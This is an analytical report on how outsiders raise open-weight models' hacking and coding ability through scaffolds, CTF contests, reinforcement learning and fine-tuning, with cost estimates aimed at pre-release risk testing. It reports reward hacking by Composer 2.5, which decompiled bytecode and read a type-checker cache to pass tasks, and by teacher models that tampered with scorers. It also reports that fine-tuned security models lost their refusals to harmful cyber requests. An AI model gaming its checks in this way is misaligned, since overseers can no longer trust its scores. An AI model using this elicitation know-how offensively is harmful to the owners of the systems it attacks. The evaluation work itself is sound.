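The two experiments differ most clearly in their baselines. Wei and colleagues compare an agent that may try many times with the same agent trying once. OpenAI counted success within 12 attempts both before and after training, so its baseline already included most of what retrying can add. A model that solves a challenge in 5% of independent attempts will solve it within 12 attempts 46% of the time. Under Wei and colleagues' comparison, that would be a ninefold improvement without any training. The limit of 20 rounds also lowered their baseline, since the agent still improved when they doubled the limit.

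The difficulty of the challenges explains part of the rest. InterCode CTF comes from a high school competition, and the unmodified agent could already solve more than half of its challenges. Many of the others were probably within reach of a second try or a better hint. On OpenAI's professional set, Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. That left plenty of room for improvement, but much less of it was easy to achieve.

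A difference between the starting models is also a plausible explanation, though the evidence for it is weaker. gpt-oss was already a heavily trained agent, while Qwen2.5-Coder often got stuck repeating the same command, which training or a better prompt might fix. But Wei and colleagues used only one model, so their results can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the benchmark. Running their five methods on gpt-oss, with OpenAI's 12-attempt baseline and professional challenges, would separate the two.

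Such a run would also fill a gap in OpenAI's test. Wallace and colleagues tried several methods besides reinforcement learning, but they don't report letting the model rewrite its instructions after a failure. That method improved results most in the Princeton experiment and would add almost nothing to the cost of the test. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least keep raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and that they show it has stopped.

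### A benchmark that plain agents nearly solved

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, had already shown that InterCode CTF left little room for improvement. Early published scores were low. GPT-4 solved 40 of the benchmark's 100 challenges in the original paper, and Google DeepMind reported 24 of 81 for Gemini 1.0. EnIGMA, an elaborate agent with special interactive tools, later solved 72 of 100. In December 2024, Palisade's *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 81 of 85 without such tools.

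These totals aren't directly comparable, because the models and the sets of excluded challenges differ. If the 15 challenges that Palisade left out all count as failures, its score falls to 81%, still higher than EnIGMA's. The experiments with a single model, GPT-4o, are more convincing. With a design close to the original benchmark's, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 challenges with one attempt and 43 with ten attempts. With Palisade's agent, it solved 79 with five attempts. The whole project took about five weeks.

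The improvements were ordinary. The agent wrote down a thought before each action, made a plan partway through, kept its full history, and had up to 30 turns and a better set of security tools. In the best version, OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the plan, which added two solved challenges. When Turtayev and colleagues undid one design choice at a time, removing the feature that forces the model to put its commands in a fixed format hurt most, losing eight challenges. gpt-oss also wasted attempts on garbled tool calls, so a stricter output format might have fixed some of what OpenAI diagnosed as weak general skill, without more training.

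Memorization may have inflated the scores. The challenges are public, and Palisade's agent sometimes submitted the flag from a different challenge. When asked to submit flags without solving the challenges, it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. Turtayev and colleagues suspect that part of the benchmark was in the training data. But memorization hardly explains why GPT-4o did so much better in one scaffold than in another, because it would have memorized the same flags in both.

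Evaluators still test with general-purpose scaffolds. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the capture-the-flag tests of Reflection's model Beam used the firm's own public scaffold, which nobody had tuned for security work. The report rates Beam's hacking ability as competent but clearly bounded. Palisade's results give a reason to ask whether that limit would hold with a better scaffold, and five weeks of outside work on the scaffold could answer the question.

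### Agents in open contests

Palisade then invited outsiders to do that kind of work. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two contests that Palisade ran in March 2025 with Hack The Box, a company that hosts security training and competitions. AI vs. Humans lasted 48 hours and offered a $7,500 prize pool. Its 20 challenges covered only cryptography and reverse engineering, so that agents could work on local files without contacting other machines. Cyber Apocalypse, an annual event held the following week, had 62 challenges of many kinds, and most required contact with outside machines.

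Palisade later entered GPT-5 in three established competitions (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs*). A person pasted each challenge into ChatGPT or used OpenAI's coding agent, and gave the model the error message if an answer failed. Developers also enter contests, as when Anthropic entered Claude in picoCTF 2025, part of the competition series that supplied InterCode's challenges.

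| Contest, 2025 | Field | Best AI result |
|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 403 teams, 158 with at least one solve | 20th, with 19 of 20 challenges |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 teams, 3,994 with at least one solve | 859th, with 20 of 62 challenges |
| picoCTF | 10,460 teams, 6,533 with at least one solve | 297th, with 32 of 41 challenges |
| ASIS CTF qualifier | 715 teams, 368 with at least one solve | 25th |
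| CorCTF | 474 teams | 49th |
| snakeCTF qualifier | 518 teams | 43rd |

Twentieth place in AI vs. Humans is in the top 5% of registered teams but only the top 13% of those that solved anything. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025) reports that 19 human teams solved all 20 challenges, so twentieth was nearly the best place available to an agent that missed one. Four of the seven agents that Palisade lists solved 19 (Hack The Box counts five of eight), so the contest could not show which of the top agents was best.

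The Cyber Apocalypse result probably understates the ability of CAI, the winning agent. *CAI* (2025) reports that the agent stood 22nd when its developers switched it off after three hours, and that human teams overtook it during the remaining days. GPT-5's placings rest on only ten solved challenges across three events. Three or four solves are evidently enough to beat about 90% of the field when most entrants solve very little. The solves are still impressive. In one, GPT-5 recovered the key of a broken signature scheme that only 8% of active teams had cracked.

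### What outsiders found that the hosts had missed

Palisade had set the difficulty of AI vs. Humans using its own agent from the InterCode work, expecting AI to solve about half of the challenges. That agent solved 14 of the 20, and five other agents solved 18 or 19. An evaluator who had tested only the in-house agent would have missed up to five challenges that AI could already solve. One of the agents that solved 19 was also Palisade's, an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code with a suitable prompt. At least on these challenges, trying a second tool would have corrected the estimate without a contest.

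The Cyber Apocalypse results are a stronger reason to invite outsiders. Palisade's best agent there solved 5 challenges and CAI solved 20. Petrov and Volkov explain that their scaffold wasn't built to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. An evaluator working alone would have had no other score to suggest that 5 might be too low.

The contests also showed how little effort some results took. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their scaffold. The entrant Imperturbable spent 17 hours adapting existing tools and matched CAI's 19 solves in AI vs. Humans, but ranked 13 places lower because it was slower. This comparison helps in judging who could repeat an attack, though few in-house teams run their own test with both 17 and 500 hours of preparation.

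Live contests have two further advantages over a fixed benchmark. Their challenges are new, which largely rules out memorized answers, and thousands of people attempt the same tasks, which provides a human comparison that no evaluator could afford to commission. Petrov and Volkov used Hack The Box's records of how long people took to estimate that agents could solve about half of the challenges that took a median participant an hour. Policymakers can interpret that estimate more easily than a benchmark percentage.

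### What the contests leave out

None of the entries that Petrov and Volkov describe involved training a model. Entrants changed prompts, tools and workflows, mostly around models they could reach only through a company's service. For an open-weight release, such contests test only the cheapest changes outsiders can make. A two-day event also gives entrants little reason to pay for a training run, which they would have to finish beforehand without seeing the tasks.

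After the event ends, people post solutions to the new challenges online, and those solutions end up in training data, so an evaluator can't reuse the same contest a year later to measure progress.

A small prize limits who enters a contest. Palisade invited nine companies that build AI for offensive security, and none accepted; most didn't reply. Of its 14 invitations, two led to an entry, one from a researcher's team and one from a frontier lab. Petrov and Volkov suspect that the companies either had no need to prove themselves in public or already did so through bug bounties, which pay for flaws found in real software. Winning the entire $7,500 would have paid CAI's developers $15 an hour. A skilled team with criminal or state backing has better offers and good reason to keep its methods private. A contest therefore gives a lower bound on what is possible, and how far that bound is below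 the true level depends partly on the prize.

### Contests after 2025

The human comparison has become harder to trust because people now compete with AI help. *The CTF scene is dead* (May 2026), an essay by a veteran competitor, argues that open scoreboards no longer measure human skill cleanly. The security firm OtterSec makes a similar complaint in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, which claims that GPT-5.5 and later models can solve a medium-hard challenge from a single prompt.

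Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams in Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark had accounts designated for AI agents. It also describes a November 2025 event where Hack The Box separated human-only teams from teams using AI. The best human team finished all 36 challenges and the best AI-assisted team finished 32, although the strongest AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster. An evaluator who wants a human baseline now needs to separate teams this way or keep a separate scoreboard for agents, as researchers did in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) when they ran autonomous agents on a campus contest's challenges.

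Some competitions are moving closer to what a tester of open-weight models would want. In CSAW's *Cyber Reasoning Challenge 2026*, student teams build systems that must find and patch flaws in real software without human help. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle* collects data on where agents help human hackers, partly to inform AI companies' safety teams. But these contests focus on whole systems or on how people and agents work together, and neither offers a bounty for training a particular model to be as dangerous as possible.

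OpenAI came close to running such an experiment when it released gpt-oss and launched a public contest on the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. According to the *Red‑Teaming Challenge* listing, teams could submit up to five previously undiscovered vulnerabilities or harmful behaviours, with reports that others can reproduce. OpenAI could have asked the same teams to beat its own security-trained gpt-oss-120b on new challenges, with a fixed allowance of GPU-hours for each team. That would have tested its worst-case estimate directly, though only after the weights were public.

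For an unreleased model, entrants would need a way to train it without getting a copy of the weights. The prizes would also have to compete with the pay for 500 hours of a security engineer's work, and the organiser would end up with models that strangers had trained to attack computers.

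## DeepSWE and Composer: outsiders train coding agents from open weights

Unlike the contest entrants, some outsiders train agents from open weights, mostly to write software. A few have disclosed far more about their methods than OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Coding suits reinforcement learning because a project's own tests can check the agent's work automatically. It also requires the skills that Wallace and colleagues found weakest in gpt-oss, such as managing slow tools and recovering from mistakes.

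A group that credits eight main contributors trained DeepSWE in six days on 64 processors. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, worked at a much larger scale, putting several times more compute into its Composer models than had gone into the open model it started from. Both projects measured gains from further training of published weights, though neither was a safety test.

### DeepSWE

In July 2025, Agentica, which develops open software for training agents, and the cloud company Together AI released a coding agent trained from Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes training the agent with reinforcement learning alone, with no recorded solutions to imitate.

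The 4,500 training tasks came from R2E-Gym, a public collection of real software problems, each with a container in which its code can run. The team excluded problems from any repository that also appears in SWE-bench Verified, its held-out set. In each rollout the model could run shell commands, search the code, edit files and submit its change. The training software then ran a sample of the project's tests, including some that had failed because of the bug and others that already passed and had to keep passing. A change that passed them all within five minutes scored 1, and anything else scored 0.

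Each training step took 64 tasks, with eight attempts at each. The final run occupied 64 H100 processors for six days, which comes to

64 × 24 × 6 = 9,216 GPU-hours

Over 200 steps, the model's single-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42%. If those steps filled the six days, the model made about 102,000 attempts, and each used a little over five minutes of one processor's time, including its share of the weight updates.

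Together AI's announcement leads with a higher figure, 59%. For that result, the model attempted each problem 16 times and other models chose among the attempts. At least one attempt was correct on 71% of the problems, so a better way of choosing would have raised the score further. Only the rise from 23% to 42% measures the effect of training.

The benchmark has since lost much of its standing. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after finding that frontier models could reproduce the official fixes from memory. OpenAI's audit, published in February 2026, also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. These flaws don't account for DeepSWE's 19-point gain, because faulty tests lower the score both before and after training, and Qwen3-32B already had any memorized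 fixes before DeepSWE's training began. But that training may have made the model better at using what it had memorized, so the gain is an imperfect measure of new skill.

Agentica and Together AI published the tasks, training code, logs and weights, which are most of what another team would lack if it tried to repeat OpenAI's runs. The instructions for rLLM, Agentica's training framework, call for a Kubernetes cluster (software that spreads containers over many machines) and recommend eight GPUs just to run the finished model. Outsiders can check the score without training anything by using the weights, which Hugging Face hosts as Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview*. The 42% is an average over 16 test runs of the same trained weights, so measuring how far the result depends on the random seed would require repeating all 9,216 GPU-hours of training.

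### The attempts that failed

Together AI also describes failed experiments, which may be the most useful part of its account for someone planning a release test.

The team first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on solutions recorded from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, with and without their reasoning, to give it a head start. This produced four starting models. The team then ran reinforcement learning on each, and none had improved after 100 steps. If those steps were as large as the final run's, the four failed runs together used twice the compute of the successful one. A budget of 9,216 GPU-hours would therefore have been enough only for someone who already knew which approach would work.

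The team also tried two other public collections of programming tasks, SWE-Smith and SWE-Gym, and saw limited improvement. The cause was often a high share of tasks on which every attempt failed. The researchers think R2E-Gym worked best because it let the model progress from easier problems to harder ones. If its tasks were about as hard for the untrained model as SWE-bench Verified, the earlier formula gives the share of useful groups as

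u(0.23) = 1 − 0.77⁸ − 0.23⁸ ≈ 88%

An evaluator who had picked only SWE-Gym would have seen a nearly flat curve and might well have concluded that Qwen3-32B was close to its limit. But the team that got this curve nearly doubled the model's score when it started again from the same model and trained on different tasks. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI's flat cybersecurity result came from its 264 challenges and not from the model.

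Qwen3-32B had more room to improve than the released gpt-oss-120b, which already scored well above the finished DeepSWE on SWE-bench Verified. This weakens the comparison, so Composer is the better test of whether an open model that is already a strong agent can gain much from more training.

### Composer's open base

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), the company confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi. Moonshot didn't object, and said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI's hosted training service under an authorised commercial partnership. Composer 2.5 followed in May, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states that it starts from the same K2.5 weights.

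Cursor has since moved away from open-weight base models. SpaceX bought the company in August, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product is now called Grok Build. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor chose to train its next model from scratch, with ten to twenty times the compute of its earlier ones.

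Before training Composer 2, Cursor compared Kimi K2.5 with two other open models, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. It tested each model's knowledge of programming, its ability to keep track of a file through many edits, and how well it predicted Cursor's own code. It also considered how efficiently each would run. Cursor chose Kimi K2.5, although GLM-5, as released, scored higher on all three coding benchmarks in the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. On Terminal-Bench, for example, GLM-5 scored 59.6% to Kimi K2.5's 47.3%.

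Cursor was well informed, and it chose the model it expected to be a better starting point over the one that was a stronger agent. A comparison of released models, like the one Thinking Machines used to judge marginal risk, would not have predicted that choice.

### How Cursor trained it

The training had two phases. In the first, which Cursor calls continued pretraining, the model learned to predict a large body of text, mostly code, much as it had in its original training. To test whether this phase helps, Cursor gave copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, three different amounts of continued pretraining and then put each through an identical reinforcement learning run. Copies that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards at the end. Wallace and colleagues describe no such phase in their cybersecurity experiments, so it is another method they could have tried on gpt-oss.

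The second phase was reinforcement learning on a large set of coding tasks, in the same scaffold Cursor's customers use. The model never trained on the same task twice, and harder tasks came up more often later in the run. When a rollout became too long for the context window, the model summarised its work and continued from the summary. The final score applied to the summaries as well as the actions, so the model learned to keep the information it would need.

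Cursor, like DeepSWE's team, dropped the original GRPO method's division by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at a task succeed, but four score 1.00 and four score 0.99 because of a small style penalty. The mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so dividing gives advantages of +1 and −1. A group with four successes and four complete failures gets the same advantages. The model would learn as much from a trivial difference in style as from the difference between working and broken code. Without the division, the advantages are ±0.005 in the first group and ±0.5 in the second.

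For Composer 2.5, Cursor also addressed the problem that one score at the end of a long rollout gives little information about which step went wrong. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the training software inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. It then computes how the model would have acted with the hint and trains the model to act that way without it, for that turn only. The method is designed to remove errors like gpt-oss's garbled tool calls, which OpenAI counted among that model's general weaknesses.

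### How much Composer gained

The table combines scores from the technical report and Cursor's product page. Where available, it includes Moonshot's scores for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot measured with its own scaffold.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 in Cursor's scaffold | Kimi K2.5 as Moonshot reports it | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3 | 36.0% | – | 61.3% | – |
| CursorBench 3.1, harder tasks | – | – | 52.2% | 63.2% |
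| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.3% | 50.8% | 61.7% | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.7% | 79.8% |

CursorBench shows the largest gain but is the least reliable guide. Cursor built it from its own engineers' sessions, which keeps the tasks out of other people's training data. But Cursor also trained Composer in the scaffold that the benchmark uses, so some of the 25-point gain must reflect familiarity with tools that Kimi K2.5 had not been trained with. This effect can be large. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 beat Kimi K2.5 by 8.6 points in Cursor's scaffold, but by only 0.7 points when compared with the score Moonshot reported for Kimi K2.5.

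The Terminal-Bench gain is better supported. Composer 2 was 10.9 points ahead of Moonshot's figure, and Composer 2.5, trained next from the same Kimi K2.5 weights, was 18.5 points ahead. Moonshot had already built Kimi K2.5 to work as an agent, so this is direct evidence against a general rule that such models have little left to gain.

Cursor also measured the model's best score over many attempts, which rose together with its average score during training. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to repeat solutions it could already find, which raises the average but not the best score. The best score matters for a release test because some attackers can retry at will.

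This training could also have produced a more capable agent than Composer, because Cursor penalised long rollouts to make the product quick on easy requests and rewarded coding style and clear communication. A team that wanted capability above all could drop those terms. But Cursor has training data that no evaluator can copy before a release. Its product page describes serving versions of Composer to customers, using their reactions as rewards and releasing improved versions several times a day.

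### What Composer's training cost

Cursor publishes no GPU-hours, but it gives the proportions. eWeek reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, put the base model's share of Composer 2's total compute at about a quarter. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's product page says that 85% of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. In units of the base model's compute, Cursor's own share was therefore

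0.75 / 0.25 = 3 for Composer 2

0.85 / 0.15 ≈ 5.7 for Composer 2.5

Turning this into GPU-hours takes an estimate of the base. AIwire (2025) quotes Moonshot as saying that it trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes an extremely sparse design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the weights, and for K2.5 that part is 32 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token:

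6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and large training runs might achieve a third of that. On those assumptions, the base used about 2.5 million H100-hours, Cursor's training for Composer 2 about 7.5 million, and its training for Composer 2.5 about 14 million. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. K2.5 had more training than K2, which would raise them, and Cursor hasn't said exactly what it counts.

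### What the environments have to provide

The two cases also show why environments can be harder to get than processors. Each attempt needs its own isolated machine, because the agent edits files and runs programs that would interfere with other attempts. DeepSWE's final run used 512 containers at once. Parallel experiments raised the total into the thousands and crashed the software that managed the containers, so the team had to rebuild that part on Kubernetes before continuing. Cursor gives every rollout a small virtual machine with a full development environment. A single cluster can hold hundreds of thousands of these machines and start more than 500 a second. All their internet traffic goes through a service that filters requests, which matters even more when training an agent to break into computers.

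The environments also have to work, because a model in a broken one wastes compute on repairs or on a task that nobody could solve. Jain, Warner and Zhai explain in *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall* how Cursor used an older model, Composer 1.5, to set up the environments for Composer 2. One agent reads a project and proposes ten commands that should run if the setup is right, along with their expected output. A second agent then has to get three of those commands working, and may make up missing files or fake database tables to do it. After five failed attempts, the software discards the environment. An evaluator with access to any decent coding agent could copy this procedure.

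Scoring takes more than running a project's tests. DeepSWE's team found that agents sometimes found a correct fix without realising it, then altered unrelated files. Rewarding those rollouts taught the model bad habits, which built up until training collapsed. The team therefore ignored any rollout that hit a limit on time, length or number of steps, so the model earned a reward only when it chose to submit.

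OpenAI's cybersecurity run fell furthest short on task variety. At 64 tasks a step, DeepSWE's 200 steps covered its 4,500 tasks almost three times. A run of the same length on OpenAI's 264 challenges would have repeated each one about 48 times. Cursor avoids repeats, which it can do only because it generates tasks. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. To make one kind, an agent deletes a feature from a working project and leaves the rest intact. The model must then rebuild the feature, and the feature's original tests score the result. OpenAI made its altered laboratory protocols on the same principle.

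The tasks must also keep pace with the model. Cursor found that Composer came to solve most of its training problems, so it selected and created harder ones during the run. If the model succeeds 95% of the time, only

u(0.95) = 1 − 0.05⁸ − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

of the groups contain a failure to learn from. A fixed set of tasks can therefore produce a flat curve in the middle of a successful run, even if it was well chosen at the start.

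More tasks give a model more opportunities for reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the intended work. In one feature-deletion task, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache from a Python type-checker and worked out its format to recover the deleted function's signature. In another case, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct an outside library's interface. Cursor caught these with automated monitoring. For an evaluator, undetected cheating inflates scores on the training tasks. It also leaves the model with less of the skill that the held-out set measures, so the final result can understate what better-guarded training would have achieved. Attackers also decompile software and reverse-engineer file formats, and here a model practised both during ordinary coding tasks.

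### Budgets side by side

GPU rental prices vary widely, so the table uses both the $2 an hour assumed earlier for gpt-oss and the $4.50 that Wei and colleagues' figures imply for Amazon in 2025. The table omits OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning because the company hasn't disclosed its GPU-hours.

| Training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 | Cost at $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Princeton-led study's hacking agent | 8 | $16 | $36 |
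| DeepSWE, final run | 9,216 | $18,000 | $41,000 |
| What $1 million buys | 222,000 to 500,000 | $1 million | $1 million |
| gpt-oss-120b, original training | 2.1 million | $4.2 million | $9.5 million |
| Composer 2, Cursor's share (rough estimate) | 7.5 million | $15 million | $34 million |
| Composer 2.5, Cursor's share (rough estimate) | 14 million | $28 million | $63 million |

DeepSWE used 1,152 times as much compute as the Princeton-led study allowed, and $1 million would buy between 24 and 54 runs of DeepSWE's size. That is enough for many failed settings, several seeds and a much longer final run. DeepSWE also started from a weaker agent, so it is a low estimate of what OpenAI's imagined attacker could afford.

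That attacker probably couldn't afford Composer, though at the low end of the estimate Composer 2 might just fit a budget of several million dollars. It also took more people, with 54 contributors named in the technical report compared with eight main contributors to DeepSWE.

A 2026 price gives a rough check on the cost of the rollouts. Composer 2.5 costs an average of $0.44 per task on a later version of CursorBench, at Cursor's list prices. At that rate, DeepSWE's roughly 102,000 attempts would cost about $45,000, close to the higher of the two figures in the table. Containers and building the tasks would cost extra, and neither team gives a price for building the tasks.

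Larger open models need more hardware, but access to it is improving quickly. On August 28, about a month after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, Feng and Bertoncini (2026) announced in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* that Applied Compute, which sells model training, could fine-tune the model for customers. Producing rollouts takes two servers with Nvidia's newer B300 processors, and a full training checkpoint takes up 28 terabytes. In a trial, the company trained Kimi K3 on a long coding task for 50 steps in under a day and matched what a model of about 300 billion parameters had reached in several days. The company is promoting its own service, and it gives neither the scores nor the price.

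Feng and Bertoncini also describe a bug relevant to any evaluator who tries this alone. The software that ran the model kept a stored copy of some weights and didn't refresh it after each update, so the rollouts came from a mixture of old and new weights. Nothing crashed, and an evaluator who missed the bug would have seen disappointing scores and could easily have blamed the model.

Cursor is close to the kind of company that METR found missing from OpenAI's adversary model, except that it sells Composer as a service and keeps the weights private. If such a company released its weights, an attacker with a few thousand dollars could start from a model that had already received tens of millions of dollars' worth of further training.

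## Feyospace-v1: a seven-person team trains security agents

DeepSWE and Composer came out of attempts to build better programmers. In *Feyospace-v1*, Li, W and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to hack. They trained three open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family to trigger known flaws in real software and to solve capture-the-flag challenges.

The team has seven members and publishes as Vera Praxis Lab, which it describes as independent. Only the first author, Zongjie Li, signs with a full surname. The other six use first names that match those of NASA's Mercury astronauts, and the paper's subtitle calls the group the Cyber Mercury Seven, so outsiders can't easily tell how much experience the team brought to the project. The paper describes the work's purpose as defensive and states that all exploit work stayed inside the team's own sandboxes.

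The three starting models have 27, 35 and 122 billion parameters. For each token, the smallest uses all of its parameters, while the other two use about 3 billion and 10 billion respectively.

The published results come entirely from supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues write that they have since begun reinforcement learning on the finished models. The project is still relevant to agentic reinforcement learning because both need the same environments and automatic scorers. OpenAI had also tried supervised training on gpt-oss, with almost no gain.

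### What the models trained on

| Source of the environments | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary programming tasks in several languages | 27,502 |
| Published software vulnerabilities | 69,854 |
| Capture-the-flag challenges from the team's own collection | 9,312 |
| Security fixes in the history of the Linux kernel | 12,993 |
| Tasks that ask for a complete exploit, rebuilt from the three security groups above | 1,601 |
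| Emulated firmware from routers, cameras and similar devices | 1,003 |
| Physical devices | 374 |

Each security environment can be reset to a clean state and has a program that checks whether the attack worked. To build the Linux kernel environments, the team's software searched 428,000 kernel changes, picked out 38,519 security fixes and ended up with 12,993 working environments, about 3% of the changes it started with. For the physical devices, the team bought stock from several vendors in a Shenzhen electronics market and rented about 55% of the hardware.

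Stronger models, called teachers, then attempted the tasks. The team ran each environment one to three times and kept only successful rollouts. A successful rollout can still be a bad example, because the teacher may have found the published fix online or tampered with the scorer. Fixed rules therefore flagged suspicious actions, a language model judged the evidence, and people reviewed unclear cases. This audit accepted 85% of the successful rollouts, rejected 6% and sent 9% for review.

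The final training set holds 164,269 trajectories. Of these, 28,177 come from ordinary programming and 136,092 from the security and hardware environments.

### Is compute the smaller problem?

Li and colleagues argue that the supply of executable environments, reliable examples of long tasks, and access to strong teachers limit the training of open models for cyber ability more than model size does, though people usually focus on size. Their best evidence comes from the audit, where only the strongest model available to them judged rollouts reliably, and using it made checking the rollouts cost much more than producing them. They also note that running the teachers and filtering their work can cost more than training the student.

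Much of that expense is also compute, since teacher and judge models run on processors too. The paper's description of its training set-up gives no GPU-hours, so readers can't compare the two costs. Li and colleagues also mention "severe funding constraints" that ruled out some training and large comparison experiments. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a team like this spends more on preparing examples than on adjusting weights. DeepSWE's team had a similar experience when the same model improved on one collection of tasks but hardly at all on two others.

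Student models with fewer than about 300 billion parameters learned reliably from teachers that wrote out their reasoning in detail, but not from the terser reasoning of the most capable models, apparently because the students couldn't fill in the missing steps. Some of the suitable teachers have public weights, so an outsider may not need access to a closed company's best model.

The paper presents five techniques for overcoming these shortages but reports that two of them supplied none of the final training data. The evaluation compares each finished model only with its starting point, not with versions trained on part of the data, so it doesn't show which parts of the data produced the gains.

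### How much the models improved

The main test was CyberGym, which Meta also used for Muse Spark. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built it from 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. In the usual setting, called Level 1, an agent receives a description of a known flaw and the code from before the fix. It must produce an input that triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the repaired one. Li and colleagues also pooled three capture-the-flag suites: Cybench, NYU CTF Bench and a set from the security company XBOW.

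| Starting model | CyberGym, before and after | Gain in points | Capture-the-flag, before and after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | 9.75% → 51.29% | 41.54 | 33.23% → 46.23% | 13.00 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 54.51% → 63.24% | 8.73 | 45.51% → 52.21% | 6.70 |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 29.07% → 50.07% | 21.00 | 28.31% → 40.09% | 11.78 |
| Average | 31.11% → 54.87% | 23.76 | 35.68% → 46.18% | 10.49 |

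The abstract gives the average gains as 23.76% and 10.49%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the average CyberGym score rose by about 76%.

The 35-billion-parameter model accounts for 58% of the total CyberGym gain. It started at 9.75%, while the smaller 27-billion model started at 54.51%, so the larger model was probably failing for reasons beyond a lack of security knowledge. In a sample of 200 tasks, the untrained model submitted more than ten candidate inputs on 10% of tasks, using the checker's replies as a guide, and after training it did so on 1%. Li and colleagues read the transcripts and concluded that the trained model worked out a better input before submitting anything.

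With 1,507 tasks, a score near 63% has a standard error of

√(0.63 × 0.37 / 1,507) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

Even the smallest CyberGym gain, 8.73 points, is therefore well above the noise from the choice of tasks. The capture-the-flag results are less certain. On NYU CTF Bench, the 35-billion-parameter model rose from 21.28% to 28.19%. Those percentages fit a set of 188 challenges, which would make the gain 13 challenges, and each score has a standard error of about three points.

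CyberGym probably makes the training look more effective than it was, because its tasks have almost the same form as those in the project's largest group of environments. In that group, too, the model receives vulnerable code, sometimes with a description of the flaw, and has to trigger the flaw. This similarity would help explain why the average gain on CyberGym was more than twice the gain on capture-the-flag challenges. CyberGym's flaws are public, and the training environments came from public vulnerability records, so an outside reviewer should first check whether any flaws appear in both.

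The paper gives evidence on whether an attacker could get a good hacking agent by first training a good general programmer, which OpenAI's cybersecurity run left open. Li and colleagues tested two coding models that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model. The original Qwen model scored 19.68% on NYU CTF Bench, while the two coding models scored 23.40% and 4.79%. General coding practice evidently doesn't carry over to hacking by itself, at least in models of this size.

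### Where the gains stopped

Triggering a flaw usually means making a program crash or misbehave. Turning that into control of the machine is much harder, and here the training achieved little. ExploitBench, the test on which Kimi K3 never reached full code execution, awards credit in five tiers, and none of the three trained models reached either of the top two.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained a 125-billion-parameter Qwen model only on exploit tasks. Its share of the available credit rose from 12.96% to 19.05%, and it got further in exploiting two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but it did not gain full control in either case. They report that a model with about 300 billion parameters has produced complete exploits, but they describe those results as preliminary.

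Microsoft, a much richer developer, met the same obstacle. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Says New Cybersecurity AI Model Helps MDASH Score 95.95%* (2026) reports that the company's first security-specific model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, scored zero in every category of ExploitGym, another test of exploit writing. The headline's 95.95% is the CyberGym score of Microsoft's whole system, which sends the hardest tenth of its tasks to GPT-5.4.

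The training also weakened the Qwen models' refusals, though the team hadn't intended this. On a test of harmful cybersecurity requests, the trained models complied more often than their starting versions in five of six comparisons. When the requests came as a persistent conversation, all three trained models complied at least 86% of the time. Li and colleagues did no separate safety training, which they call a necessary next step. An evaluator who trains a model for capability should measure its refusals again after training.

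### What tenth place is worth

Li and colleagues state that the trained 27-billion-parameter model ranked tenth on CyberGym's official leaderboard on September 1, 2026. TrendAI (2026), one of the leaders, had announced a score of 97% six days earlier, almost 34 points above the trained model's score.

The leaderboard ranks whole systems, including their scaffolds, and covers only those that someone submits. Wang and colleagues also count a task as solved if any of an entry's trials succeeds, which favours entries with more trials. Li and colleagues used the same scaffold for all open models in their own tests, and three models they had not trained scored higher than theirs. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 70.74%, GLM-5.3 scored 80.6% and Kimi K3 scored 82.9%. Someone who wants the strongest open model for this kind of work can download one of those.

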